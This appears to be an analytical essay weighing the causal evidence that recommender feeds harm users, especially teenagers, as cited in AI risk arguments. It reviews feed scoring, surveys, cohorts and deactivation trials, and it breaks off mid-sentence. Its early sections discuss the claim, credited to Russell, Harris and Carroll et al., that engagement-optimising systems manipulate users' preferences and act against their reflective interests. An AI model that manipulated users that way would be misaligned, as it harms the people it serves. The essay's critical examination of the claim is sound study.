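# How Strong Is the Causal Evidence for Recommender Harms Cited in AI Risk Arguments?

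## What the argument claims and how to split it into testable parts

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will react to each. Amazon began using one in the late 1990s to suggest purchases. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s, and recommenders now fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X.

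People who write about AI risk often describe recommender feeds as the first large case of misaligned AI harming people. A system is misaligned when it pursues an objective that differs from what its users, its makers or society want. These writers most often cite damage to teenagers' mental health. Their argument combines claims about software, adolescents and whole populations, and the evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

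### How a feed works

Social media platforms have far more posts available than anyone could read. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes how they choose which to show in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A fast, rough process first cuts the pool to a few hundred candidates. A machine-learned model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate in various ways, based mostly on how similar users reacted to similar posts. The platform combines those estimates into one score per post and shows the posts in roughly descending order, with some adjustments, such as keeping one prolific author from filling the screen.

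X, formerly Twitter, has published its version. In the description that X (2026) released with its code in May, candidates come partly from accounts the user follows and partly from a search across the whole platform. The model predicts the probability of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

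Score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them sinks.

The May description left out the size of the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, dates their release to 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the August code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of actions other people have already taken. Many users misread them, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be huge for a tiny predicted probability to make any difference.

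A small example shows how such a sum can go wrong. The system is choosing between two posts for a user with a bad knee. Post A is a physiotherapist's thread about knee pain, and post B mocks the user's home town. If asked that evening, the user would say that only A was worth reading. The probabilities below are invented. The weights for likes and replies are X's from August 2026. The weight for tapping "not interested" is from the same month and comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code.

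| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.001 | −0.043 | 0.003 | −0.130 |
| Total | | | 0.107 | | 0.190 |

B ranks first even though the user is five times as likely to like A, because an angry reply earns so many points. The score does not include the evening verdict. The result is fragile, since A would win if the predicted chance of "not interested" on B were 0.5 percent instead of 0.3. X's engineers also seem to know about the problem. In early December 2026, Mick found labels in the code for posts that push people to reply, along with a note from X that such posts earn no points for predicted replies. With that label, B's score would fall to −0.110. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live because the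 last switch is missing from the public code.

Facebook ran into a similar problem earlier. In 2018 it began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a similar weighted sum. It said it wanted to show more from friends and family and less from brands and media. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. By 2019 the company had realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this change also backfired, because divisive posts reliably attract comments, but the leaked documents he relied on are inconclusive.

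### How writers on AI risk use the case

The best-known version of the argument is a passage in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He describes feed algorithms as built to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item shown to them. Russell says that such an algorithm does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than to look for items the user already likes, because it can more reliably show a predictable user items they will click on. In his account, people with extreme political views click more predictably, so the algorithm learns to modify its environment, here the user's mind, and pushes people towards the extremes. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences. He closes by asking the reader to imagine what a really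 intelligent algorithm could do.

Russell's passage is about politics, not teenage mental health, and it describes a specific mechanism. Even some readers who accept that mechanism in principle have doubted that it operates in practice, because matching existing tastes is a much easier way to get clicks. The passage's account of what recommenders optimize is also somewhat out of date. In 2012, YouTube replaced click-through with expected watch time as its main target, after optimizing for clicks had filled the site with clickbait thumbnails. Russell's argument can still hold, since watch time could reward the same manipulation.

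Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two campaigners on technology and attention, presented the other popular version of the argument in a 2023 talk, *The A.I. Dilemma*. They called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, and generative models such as GPT-3 the second. They said that a fairly simple system, which picked the next photo or video to keep people scrolling, was enough to produce information overload, addiction, the sexualisation of children, shorter attention spans, polarisation and a breakdown of democracy. They added that nobody had intended these harms and that the engineers were only trying to maximise engagement. They argued that society failed to fix social media because it had become entangled with it, so it should act on generative AI before it becomes entangled with that too.

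Harris went further in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, describing the AI behind social media as "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". "Went rogue" is hard to defend if it means that the system escaped its makers' control. According to Mick's record, X's engineers changed the weight on "not interested" four times between August and early December 2026. Companies set these weights, though they may well fail to foresee the effects, as Facebook did in 2018.

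In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, gives the shortest and most careful recent version of the argument. Altman describes the alignment problem as getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, and cites social media feeds as an example of failure. Feeds are very good at keeping people scrolling, Altman writes, but they do it by exploiting something in the brain that overrides long-term preference. This claim would be true even if Instagram had never made a teenager depressed. Altman also says the algorithms clearly understand people's short-term preferences, which overstates their accuracy a little. According to Narayanan, users engage with less than 1 percent of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and a little over 5 percent on TikTok. Narayanan thinks the systems are powerful in the aggregate but rather poor at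 predicting any one person's behavior.

### The six claims

So these writers share an example and rely on different facts about it. Six claims cover what they need between them.

1. *Objective.* Platforms rank feeds for engagement, which means measured activity such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent. Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for the thing people care about.
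2. *Divergence.* This ranking departs from what users would choose on reflection.
3. *Harm.* Using the platforms damages users, above all teenagers' mental health.
4. *Attribution.* The ranking does the damage, and not some other feature of the platform.
5. *Scale.* The damage is large enough to move the mental health of a whole population.
6. *Preference change.* The systems raise engagement by altering what users want, as distinct from serving the wants they already have.

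Altman's sentence depends only on the objective and divergence claims. Russell's passage depends on the preference change claim. The familiar statement that misaligned recommenders caused a crisis in teenage mental health depends on the objective, divergence, harm, attribution and scale claims, and it fails if any one of them is false. For example, cruel private messages on a platform could make teenagers miserable even if its ranking caused no harm. That would be a good reason to regulate the platform, but it wouldn't show that the recommender was misaligned.

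Conversely, a feed could fill people's evenings with things they would rather not have watched without changing their scores on a depression questionnaire. Weak evidence of harm to mental health is therefore not evidence that feeds are well aligned.

### The statistical tools

Harm, attribution and scale are causal claims about people, and a few ideas from statistics come up whenever researchers test them.

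Studies measure mental health with different questionnaires, so researchers put their results on a common scale by dividing by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores normally spread:

Effect in SDs = (average score in one group − average score in the other) ÷ SD

Whether an effect is "small" depends a good deal on whether one is considering a patient or a population. If depression scores have an SD of 5 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is half a point. When scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves an average person from the 50th percentile to the 54th, while an effect of 0.5 SD moves them to the 69th. But if 10 percent of teenagers are above the cutoff for a likely disorder and everyone's score rises by 0.1 SD, the share above the cutoff increases to about 11.9 percent. In a large country, that increase represents a great many teenagers.

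Surveys more often report a correlation. A correlation of 0.1 between use and symptoms means that people one SD above average in use score, on average, 0.1 SD above average in symptoms. It does not mean that use caused the symptoms. A confounder, a third factor that affects both social media use and mental health, can create or distort a correlation. For example, parents' fighting may make a teenager sleep badly, feel low and spend the night on TikTok. Causation can also run the other way, if low mood leads people to use their phones more. Researchers can adjust for confounders they have measured but can do little about the others.

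Random assignment deals with both problems. If a coin toss decides who quits Instagram for a month, the quitters and the others will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. Any difference at the end comes from quitting or from chance, and the larger the sample, the smaller the difference chance could plausibly produce. Researchers call this kind of experiment a deactivation trial. When they cannot assign access at random, they look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changed some people's access and not others' for reasons unrelated to their mental health, such as a service opening in one place before another.

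Even a perfect trial answers only the question built into its design. Statisticians call that question the estimand: the exact causal quantity a study tries to measure, which means which change, for whom, for how long and at what scale. Much of the quarrel over social media is between people with different estimands in mind. Write Y(own, peers) for a teenager's symptom score, where each entry is 1 for being on the platform and 0 for being off it. A deactivation trial changes one person's use while peers carry on, which makes it a local intervention. It measures

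Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

A law that took a whole age group off the platform would be a global intervention, and its effect would be

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0)

The two differ when the effect of being offline depends on whether everyone else is online. If being the only one in the class without Snapchat makes a teenager lonely, the trial understates what the law would achieve. If teenagers who quit still get invited to events because their friends keep organising them online, the trial may overstate the law's effect.

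Platforms have the same difficulty with their own experiments. They test a change by giving it to a random subset of users and measuring, say, how many open the app each day. This method assumes that each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's, and Narayanan points out that collective harms violate that assumption. If a ranking change damages public debate, the damage affects both the users who got the change and those who didn't, so the comparison shows no difference between them.

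### What evidence could test each claim

The objective claim is the easiest to check because code, engineers' papers and internal documents can show what companies built. This evidence largely supports the claim. Engagement is the core of the ranking on every major platform Narayanan examined. Platforms rely on it because they learn within seconds whether a user reacted to a post, whereas nobody can trace that post's effect on the user's loyalty or happiness a year later. YouTube's engineers explained in 2016 that they trained on viewing data rather than surveys or thumbs-up because they had orders of magnitude more of it.

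However, platforms also use signals other than engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a day-long workshop of 18 people, with seven major platforms represented. It concludes that these signals have much unrealised potential for platforms and for society, and that the quantity and quality of the data are among the obstacles to using them. Platforms' financial interests are another obstacle. In early 2021 Facebook used surveys to train a model to identify posts that users considered "bad for the world". The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version.

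To test for divergence, researchers need a measure of what users want that does not come from their clicks. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) explain that recommenders predict clicks as a way to identify preferences, but people can click mindlessly. This makes a gap between clicks and preferences almost certain, but researchers still have to measure its size and direction.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues compared X users' feeds with their values. They had 715 users complete a questionnaire on 19 basic human values, such as humility and hedonism. They then used the same values to score the posts in each person's "Following" feed, which draws on accounts the person chose, and in the algorithmic "For You" feed. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified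 into "For You" than posts that matched them, apparently because people engage more with what they disagree with. This is good evidence that the ranking departs from users' stated values, but weaker evidence that it departs from what they would choose on reflection, since plenty of people would say on reflection that they want to see what the other side thinks. Epstein concedes that a feed re-ranked by values might do little more than echo the user's tastes. A more direct test would ask people which posts they were glad to have seen.

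Most of the research is on harm. Surveys can show whether heavy users have more internalising symptoms (symptoms of depression and anxiety), and studies that follow the same teenagers for years can show whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first. Neither method removes confounding. Deactivation trials do, but only for the local question and for a few weeks at a time. Natural experiments can measure effects on whole communities over longer periods, provided the outside event was unrelated to anything else that affected mental health.

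None of that shows whether the ranking is responsible. Someone who quits Instagram gives up the ranking, but also direct messages, like counts, notifications and photos of parties they missed, and may gain an hour of sleep. To isolate the ranking, an experiment has to keep people on the platform and change only the order or selection of what they see. The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which isn't a neutral baseline because it is also an algorithm with its own biases. Such an experiment also changes the feed only for its participants. The people who make the posts still write for the engagement-ranked feed that everyone else has, so a participant with a chronological feed gets the same provocative posts in a different order.

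Working out the scale of the harm requires the size of the effect on one user, the share of the population exposed, and some estimate of how far one person's use affects everyone else. The result then has to be consistent with when teenage mental health got worse and in which countries. A graph in which smartphones and depression rise together is a reason to investigate, but it is compatible with a true effect of almost any size.

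Preference change is the hardest part to test, because a change in behaviour is not enough to show it. If YouTube shows a user a woodworking channel and the user goes on to watch forty of its videos, the user may have liked woodworking all along. A convincing study would assign rankings at random, measure what people want before and well after, preferably outside the feed, and show that the change in preferences increased engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022), co-authored by Russell, argues that systems trained to maximise results over a long horizon have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Whether a feed has this incentive therefore depends heavily on how it is trained. A score like X's adds up predicted reactions to a single post and has no term for the user's future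 preferences, so the incentive would have to enter some other way, perhaps through weights that a company tunes according to which users return. Evidence of the incentive would not show that any deployed feed has changed what its users want in this way.

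## How to read the surveys and the studies that follow teenagers over time

Most of the evidence on the harm claim comes from surveys. Researchers ask thousands of teenagers how long they spend on social media and how they have been feeling, and usually find that the answers are correlated. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) write that studies nearly always find worse mental health among heavy users than among light users. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, wrote *The Anxious Generation*, and this chapter is a full recent statement of the case against social media. Researchers on the other side mostly accept the link but dispute how strong it is and how much of it social media causes.

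### Thousands of analyses of the same answers

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski argued that the link was too small to justify a change in policy. They used three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents: the Youth Risk and Behaviour Survey and Monitoring the Future in the United States, and the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around the end of 2000. Orben gives a longer account in *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter.

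In surveys with tens of thousands of respondents, even a trivial correlation passes the usual test of statistical significance. These surveys also include so many questions that an analyst can pick, perhaps without noticing, the combination that gives the expected answer. Orben shows that researchers had built the depression and self-esteem scores in published papers from Monitoring the Future in many different ways.

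Specification-curve analysis, a method from Uri Simonsohn and colleagues, addresses the second trap. The analyst lists every defensible choice, such as which questions measure well-being, which measure technology use, and whether to control for things like family income. Each complete set of choices is a specification. The analyst runs a regression for each one, sorts the results from most negative to most positive, and takes the median as a summary. A plot of the sorted results also shows which choices affect the result.

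The number of specifications grows very fast. The British survey put 24 usable questions to teenagers and 25 to their caregivers, and Orben allowed the average of any subset of either list. With six measures of technology use, and controls either in or out, that makes

(2²⁴ − 1 + 2²⁵ − 1) × 6 × 2 = 603,979,752

specifications, of which Orben and Przybylski ran 20,004.

The median coefficients, which can be read much like correlations, were −0.035 and −0.005 in the American surveys and −0.032 in the British one. The minus sign means that heavier users had lower well-being. To test whether chance could explain these results, Orben and Przybylski made 500 artificial versions of each dataset with the link removed and reran the analysis on each. None gave a median as large as the real one, so the link exists, but it is tiny. In the British data, wearing glasses was linked to lower well-being about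 one and a half times as strongly as technology use was. In one of the American surveys, the link for eating potatoes was nearly as strong as the link for technology use, and the link for being bullied was more than four times as strong.

The psychologist Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reran the analysis in 2022. They first reproduced the original numbers, then analyzed social media separately from television and other screens, and girls separately from boys. They also kept one long questionnaire from dominating the others and dropped controls that social media might itself affect. With these changes, the median coefficients for social media among girls ranged from −0.11 to −0.24.

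These results conflict less than they seem to, because the original median combines many different comparisons. In the British data, only one specification in twelve paired social media use on its own with the teenagers' own answers about how they felt. The rest involved television, games, owning a computer or the caregivers' answers. The caregivers' questionnaire also includes questions about sharing toys, lying and cheating, and the median link based on caregivers' answers was about zero. The harm claim is about social media and internalising symptoms, so the narrower analysis is more relevant.

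But analysts can find what they expect by narrowing the question. Twenge and colleagues had analysed Monitoring the Future in an earlier paper, from 2017, and Orben found that their analytical choices for social media produced a result at the 12th percentile of the possible results, well towards the negative end. The British survey is the fairer test because that paper had not used it.

Choosing the controls is harder. In the British data, the median association was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them, so nearly the whole link depends on whether they should be included. Family income and the mother's own distress are likely confounders. Closeness to parents is less clear. A cold family may make a teenager both sad and constantly online, in which case the analyst has to control for closeness. But being constantly online may also make a teenager drift away from their parents and become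 sad as a result, in which case that control hides part of the harm. Answers collected on a single day are consistent with both explanations.

The comparisons with glasses and potatoes are weaker evidence than they seem, and so are the comparisons used to argue that social media is harmful. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reported that social media use was more strongly linked to girls' mental health than binge drinking, sexual assault or hard drug use were. But a correlation depends on how common something is as well as how harmful it is. An experience that raises depression scores by one standard deviation but happens to only 1 percent of teenagers has a correlation with depression of only about 0.10. Hard drugs could therefore easily be worse for a person than Instagram and still have a weaker correlation with depression.

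### How a small correlation can mean twice the depression

Jeff Hancock and colleagues ran into the blending problem again in a 2022 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 226 earlier studies. Haidt and Rausch recount that the headline result was a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. Social media use had a correlation of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. The overall measure also included social well-being. Hancock had earlier described such mixed results in Scientific American's *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation* as a trade-off between very small advantages and very small disadvantages.

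Haidt and Rausch object that averaging different outcomes together hides the ones the debate is about. They are right when the aim is to test the harm claim, because a benefit on one outcome can cancel out a harm on another. A painkiller that relieves pain but damages the liver is still harmful, even if the two effects average out to zero.

Still, 0.13 sounds small, and use would account for only 1.7 percent of the variation in depression scores. What this means for heavy users takes a short calculation. Suppose that use and symptoms both follow bell curves, and count the worst-scoring 10 percent of teenagers as depressed, which puts the cutoff 1.28 SD above the average score. With a correlation of r, teenagers whose use is u SD above average have an average symptom score of r × u, and their scores vary around it with an SD of √(1 − r²). The share of them who are depressed is the share of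 a standard bell curve that lies above

(1.28 − r × u) ÷ √(1 − r²)

For r = 0.13, the cutoff is 1.10 for users 1.5 SD above average (u = 1.5), and 13.7 percent of the curve lies above it. For users 1 SD below average, the cutoff is 1.42, and 7.7 percent lies above it.

| Correlation | Variation explained | Depressed, use 1.5 SD above average | Depressed, use 1 SD below average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
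| 0.01 | 0.01% | 10.3% | 9.8% | 1.04 |
| 0.04 | 0.2% | 11.1% | 9.3% | 1.2 |
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 13.7% | 7.7% | 1.8 |
| 0.18 | 3.2% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 2.2 |
| 0.24 | 5.8% | 17.1% | 5.9% | 2.9 |

So sceptics are correct that social media use explains less than 2 percent of the differences in depression, and campaigners are correct that heavy users have nearly twice the depression rate of light users. Both figures measure an association and don't show whether social media use causes depression.

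Real survey data can also yield both a small coefficient and a large difference in depression rates. Orben and Przybylski found a median coefficient of −0.032 in the Millennium Cohort Study, a British survey. Kelly and colleagues, in *Social Media Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (2019), analysed 10,904 14-year-olds from the same survey. About a quarter of the girls and a tenth of the boys spent five or more hours a day on social media. Those girls had depressive symptom scores 50 percent higher than girls who spent one to three hours, and for boys the gap was 35 percent. According to Haidt and Rausch, the five-hour users were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than an hour.

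A correlation can also understate the gap because it assumes a straight-line relationship. If light and moderate users feel about the same and only the heaviest users feel worse, a single coefficient averages the decline among the heaviest users with the lack of change among everyone else. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, made this criticism of another of Orben and Przybylski's papers.

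Kelly and colleagues also looked for the steps between use and depression. Heavy users reported more online harassment, worse sleep, lower self-esteem and more dissatisfaction with their bodies, all of which were associated with depressive symptoms. This chain is plausible, but the researchers measured every link at the same age, so they would have seen the same data from a girl who already hated her body and went looking for diet videos.

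### What following the same people adds

That girl is an example of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers has argued in *Nature* that this explains the associations researchers find over time: young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. Haidt argues that heavy use comes first. After Babel's *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression* tests the two views against six longitudinal studies, which question the same people repeatedly. Haidt and Rausch conclude that most of the good recent ones show use predicting later depression, while some also show depression predicting later use. Both could easily be true, since a teenager who feels low may scroll more and then feel worse.

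In the simplest longitudinal design, researchers measure use and symptoms in one year and symptoms again later, then test whether use predicts the later symptoms among teenagers who started with the same symptom score. This design measures use before the outcome, but it doesn't remove reverse causation or confounding, because a questionnaire captures a teenager's state of mind imperfectly.

A hypothetical example shows how much confounding can remain after adjusting for earlier symptoms. Suppose that social media has no effect on depression, but some teenagers have a lasting vulnerability to depression that correlates at 0.2 with social media use and at 0.8 with symptom scores in each of two surveys. Social media use will then correlate with symptoms at 0.16 in both surveys, and adjusting for symptoms in the first survey will lower the coefficient only to about 0.06. A careful researcher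 would report that social media use predicts later depression even after controlling for earlier depression. That effect would be spurious, yet about as large as many of the effects in this literature.

A stricter design compares each teenager with themselves. It splits a person's use in any year into two parts:

use this year = the person's own average + this year's deviation from it

A study might include a girl who averages four hours of use a day and a boy who averages one. A between-person comparison tests whether teenagers like the girl are more depressed than teenagers like the boy. A within-person comparison tests whether the girl's symptoms rise above her own usual level after a year in which she averages five hours. Her temperament, genes and upbringing are the same every year, so they don't affect the within-person comparison to the extent that their influence is also constant.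 Researchers often make this comparison with a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which estimates both how use predicts later symptoms and how symptoms predict later use.

Changes in a teenager's life can still confound these studies. If a girl's parents separate, her social media use and her symptoms may both go up that year. The studies can also miss reverse causation, because low mood can send someone to their phone within the hour and most of them ask only once a year.

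The stricter within-person design detects harm from changes in use but little of the harm from steady use. A girl who spends five hours a day on TikTok every year from 12 to 16 never deviates from her average, so she contributes nothing to the estimate, even if those hours are making her miserable. A within-person result of zero is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Studies that made the split before 2026 found little effect. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media’s enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, described the effects as small at best, running in both directions and dependent on the method of analysis. Beeres, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Social Media and Mental Health Among Early Adolescents in Sweden*, found that heavier users had more symptoms but saw no sign that increased use led to more symptoms. They suggested that heavy use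 may indicate poor mental health rather than be a risk factor for it.

### The cohorts of 2026

Results from several large cohorts have come out this year. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues, 2026) followed London pupils for about two years from the first year of secondary school. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used yearly surveys of Melbourne children recruited at age nine. The education blogger Pedro summarises a five-year Swedish study by Martina Zetterqvist and colleagues in *Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health?* (2026), and an American study by Alva Tang and colleagues in a later post, *Social media and young people's mental health* (2026).

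Two more studies came out in January, an Australian one by Ben Singh and colleagues and one by Qiqi Cheng and colleagues at the University of Manchester. HealthDay's *Moderate Social Media Use Tied to the Best Well-Being Outcomes in Teens* (2026) reports on the Australian study, and Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) discusses both.

All six relied on the teenagers' own reports of their use. Some give their results as odds ratios. The odds of depression are the chance of having it divided by the chance of not having it. If 10 percent of light users are depressed, an odds ratio of 1.70 for heavy users means that about 16 percent of heavy users are.

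| Cohort | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | About 2,350, aged 11–12 and again at 13–15 | Over 3 hours a day against 30 minutes or less | Odds ratios of 1.70 for clinically significant depressive symptoms and 1.60 for anxiety |
| Melbourne | 1,195, use at 12–18 and symptoms a year later | Over 2 hours a day against under 1 hour | 6.3 more per 100 with high depressive symptoms; 10.8 more among girls aged 12–13 |
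| Sweden | Over 3,000, aged 15 and again five years later | More time against less | Slightly more anxiety and depression, but no link after adjustment |
| Australia | 100,991, school grades 4–12, over three years | Highest after-school use against moderate use | Odds ratios for low well-being of 3.13 (girls) and 2.25 (boys) in grades 7–9 |
| Manchester | 25,000, aged 11–14, over three school years | Heavier or increasing use | No rise in anxiety or depression the following year |
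| United States | 9,747, from age 9–10, over four years | More use than the child's own usual level | Slightly poorer cognitive control, which predicted slightly more depressive symptoms |

The Melbourne study is probably the best of those that found harm. Vijayakumar and colleagues adjusted for symptoms, bullying, parental support, sleep, exercise and social media use, all measured the year before the use they were testing. They used their model to predict every teenager's risk at each level of use, averaged the predictions for each level, and took the difference between the averages. The 95 percent confidence interval for the main result runs from 2.7 to 9.9 extra cases per 100, so even if the model is right, the effect could be rather small or fairly large.

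Some results don't fit the usual account well. The association with anxiety was close to zero for girls and clearer for boys, although Hancock's meta-analysis found a stronger correlation with anxiety than with depression. The researchers also had to fill in missing data statistically for the 79 percent of participants who lacked at least one answer.

Shen and colleagues controlled for earlier emotional and peer problems, but they measured these with a different questionnaire from the ones they used for depression and anxiety two years later. Such imperfect adjustment can leave a spurious effect in the results. When they added their controls, the odds ratio for the severity of depressive symptoms fell from 1.80 to 1.47, and better controls might have lowered it further.

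Pupils who spent one or two hours a day were not clearly worse off than those who spent almost none, so if the effect is real, it falls mostly on the heaviest users. Poor sleep statistically accounted for 11 to 33 percent of the associations. But the researchers measured sleep at the same time as use, and some children pick up the phone because they can't sleep.

By contrast, Zetterqvist and colleagues found that the link vanished once they accounted for differences already present at 15, such as emotional problems, impulsivity and parental support. Someone who believes in the harm can reasonably reply that a 15-year-old may have been on Instagram for years already, and that Instagram may have caused some of those emotional problems, so adjusting for them would erase the effect. Five years is also a long gap, and use at 15 may be a poor predictor of use at 19. In announcing the study, Karolinska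 Institutet (2026) notes that the researchers measured use in 2017 and did not cover younger teenagers.

Age could explain part of the disagreement. In Melbourne the estimated effects at 12 and 13 were about double those later in adolescence. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 365 Australians aged 10 to 15, with more symptoms in those who had started using social media younger. But it surveyed them only once, so the reason may be that anxious children start earlier.

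Age cannot explain the Manchester result, since Cheng and colleagues studied 11- to 14-year-olds and found no effect. They also found no sign that it mattered whether pupils chatted actively or scrolled passively. The most likely reason the Manchester and Melbourne results differ is that the two teams asked different questions. In Melbourne, Vijayakumar and colleagues compared heavy users with light users because they considered within-person results hard to turn into policy. The Manchester findings, at least as Techdirt relays them, concern what happened after pupils increased their use. If vulnerable teenagers are drawn to social media and it does them no harm, the first comparison will show a difference and the second won't. The same will happen if social media does harm slowly, through years of steady use. Techdirt concludes that time on social media does not cause mental health problems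 at all, but surveys a year apart can't establish that. They could also miss an effect that comes and goes within weeks, which is easier to detect in trials where people quit.

In the Australian study, well-being was best among moderate users and worse among non-users and heavy users, which Techdirt treats as evidence against Haidt and age limits. In grades 10 to 12, the odds of low well-being were three times as high for boys who used no social media as for moderate users, and 1.79 times as high for girls. But a 17-year-old with no social media is unusual, and may be isolated, ill or living with very strict parents. Sceptics often raise this kind of objection about heavy users, and it applies equally to non-users. The highest odds ratios in the table are also for heavy use, so it is strange to cite the study as evidence that heavy use is fine.

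Tang and colleagues found that children who used social media more than was usual for them had slightly poorer cognitive control (the ability to hold attention and stop an automatic response) two years later, and that poorer control predicted slightly more depressive symptoms two years after that. Both coefficients were about 0.06 in size, so the path from use to depression, which is their product, is less than 0.004 SD, too small for a parent to notice. When children were compared with each other, those who used more social media on average had better cognitive control, and their use had no significant link with depression or anxiety.

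Most of these results are consistent with a modest causal effect that is larger for younger teenagers and for the heaviest users. They are also consistent with no effect and incomplete adjustment for confounders, though the long list of controls in the Melbourne study makes this somewhat less likely there. The Manchester results are hard to reconcile with a large effect on the average teenager from an extra hour or so a day.

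### Hours are a poor measure

These studies all rely on teenagers' estimates of their own technology use, which are not very accurate. *Discussion*, the closing chapter of Orben's thesis, reports that different measures of use did not agree well with each other. The Usual retrospective questions, which ask people how long they typically spend, gave the most negative correlations with well-being, between −0.15 and 0.01. Orben and Przybylski later argued that there was no meaningful link when use was measured with time diaries, in which teenagers log what they do through the day. Twenge and colleagues replied that, in the diary data, twice as many heavy users as light users were depressed, with the clearest pattern among girls. The two groups are again disagreeing about whether to look at averages or extremes, but the diary data do suggest that faulty memory does not fully explain the link.

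Bad measurement can push the result either way. If the errors are random, they weaken the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × accuracy of the use measure × accuracy of the symptom measure

Here accuracy means the correlation between the reported value and the true one. If accuracy is 0.5 for hours and 0.8 for symptoms, a true correlation of 0.30 shows up as 0.12, so researchers who find weak links are understating the real ones.

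But the errors may not be random. A teenager in a bad mood may give gloomy answers to everything, including how much time they waste on their phone. That would create a correlation between reported phone use and low mood even if actual use and mood were unrelated. This could explain the gap between the teenagers' and caregivers' answers in the British data, but the gap could also arise because parents don't know when their children are unhappy.

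Some researchers now use the screen time that phones record. For *Objectively measured social media use and psychosocial wellbeing among adolescent girls*, researchers collected screenshots of usage from 259 Finnish girls and followed them for a year. Their clearest finding, though, came from a questionnaire on social media addiction. Addiction scores and anxiety each predicted the other over the year.

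*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* gives a similar result for American children. High or increasing addictive use was associated with suicidal behaviour and worse mental health, but total screen time at the start of the study was not. Perhaps loss of control matters rather than the number of hours. However, addiction scales partly measure distress. The Bergen scale, which the Finnish team used, includes a question about whether people go on social media to forget their personal problems, and a depressed teenager is more likely to say yes.

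Measuring hours of use also leaves out what was on the screen. In the London and Melbourne data, an evening of messages from close friends counts the same as an evening of strangers' diet videos selected by the feed, so even a fully reliable causal estimate from such data would not test the attribution claim.

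## How to read trials in which people quit or cut down

Deactivation trials avoid the confounding that affects the surveys, at least for the people who take part and for as long as they stay off. In the largest of these trials, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) also checked the survey methods by using between-person and within-person comparisons to estimate the effect of social media on their own participants. They report that both sets of estimates differed from the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

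So a good trial deserves more weight than a good survey. But trials of quitting Facebook can't be blinded, because participants know whether they have quit, and nearly all the participants so far have been adults.

### How a deactivation trial works

Many later trials resemble the one in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020), which ran before the US midterm elections of November 2018. The researchers recruited through Facebook advertisements, which reached 1.9 million users and produced 2,897 people to randomise. They asked volunteers how much money they would want for four weeks without Facebook, paid a randomly chosen group to do it, and checked that their accounts stayed off. Then everyone answered questions about their mood, their politics and how they had spent their time. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) summarises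 the main comparison as one between 580 people who deactivated and 1,081 who didn't.

Those who quit spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less polarised. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and many still used Facebook less after the payments stopped.

Some people always log back in before the time is up. It is tempting to drop them from the analysis, but the people who stick it out may be more disciplined or have fuller lives than the people who don't, and then the groups are no longer alike. Researchers instead compare everyone assigned to quit with everyone assigned to carry on, and scale up the difference:

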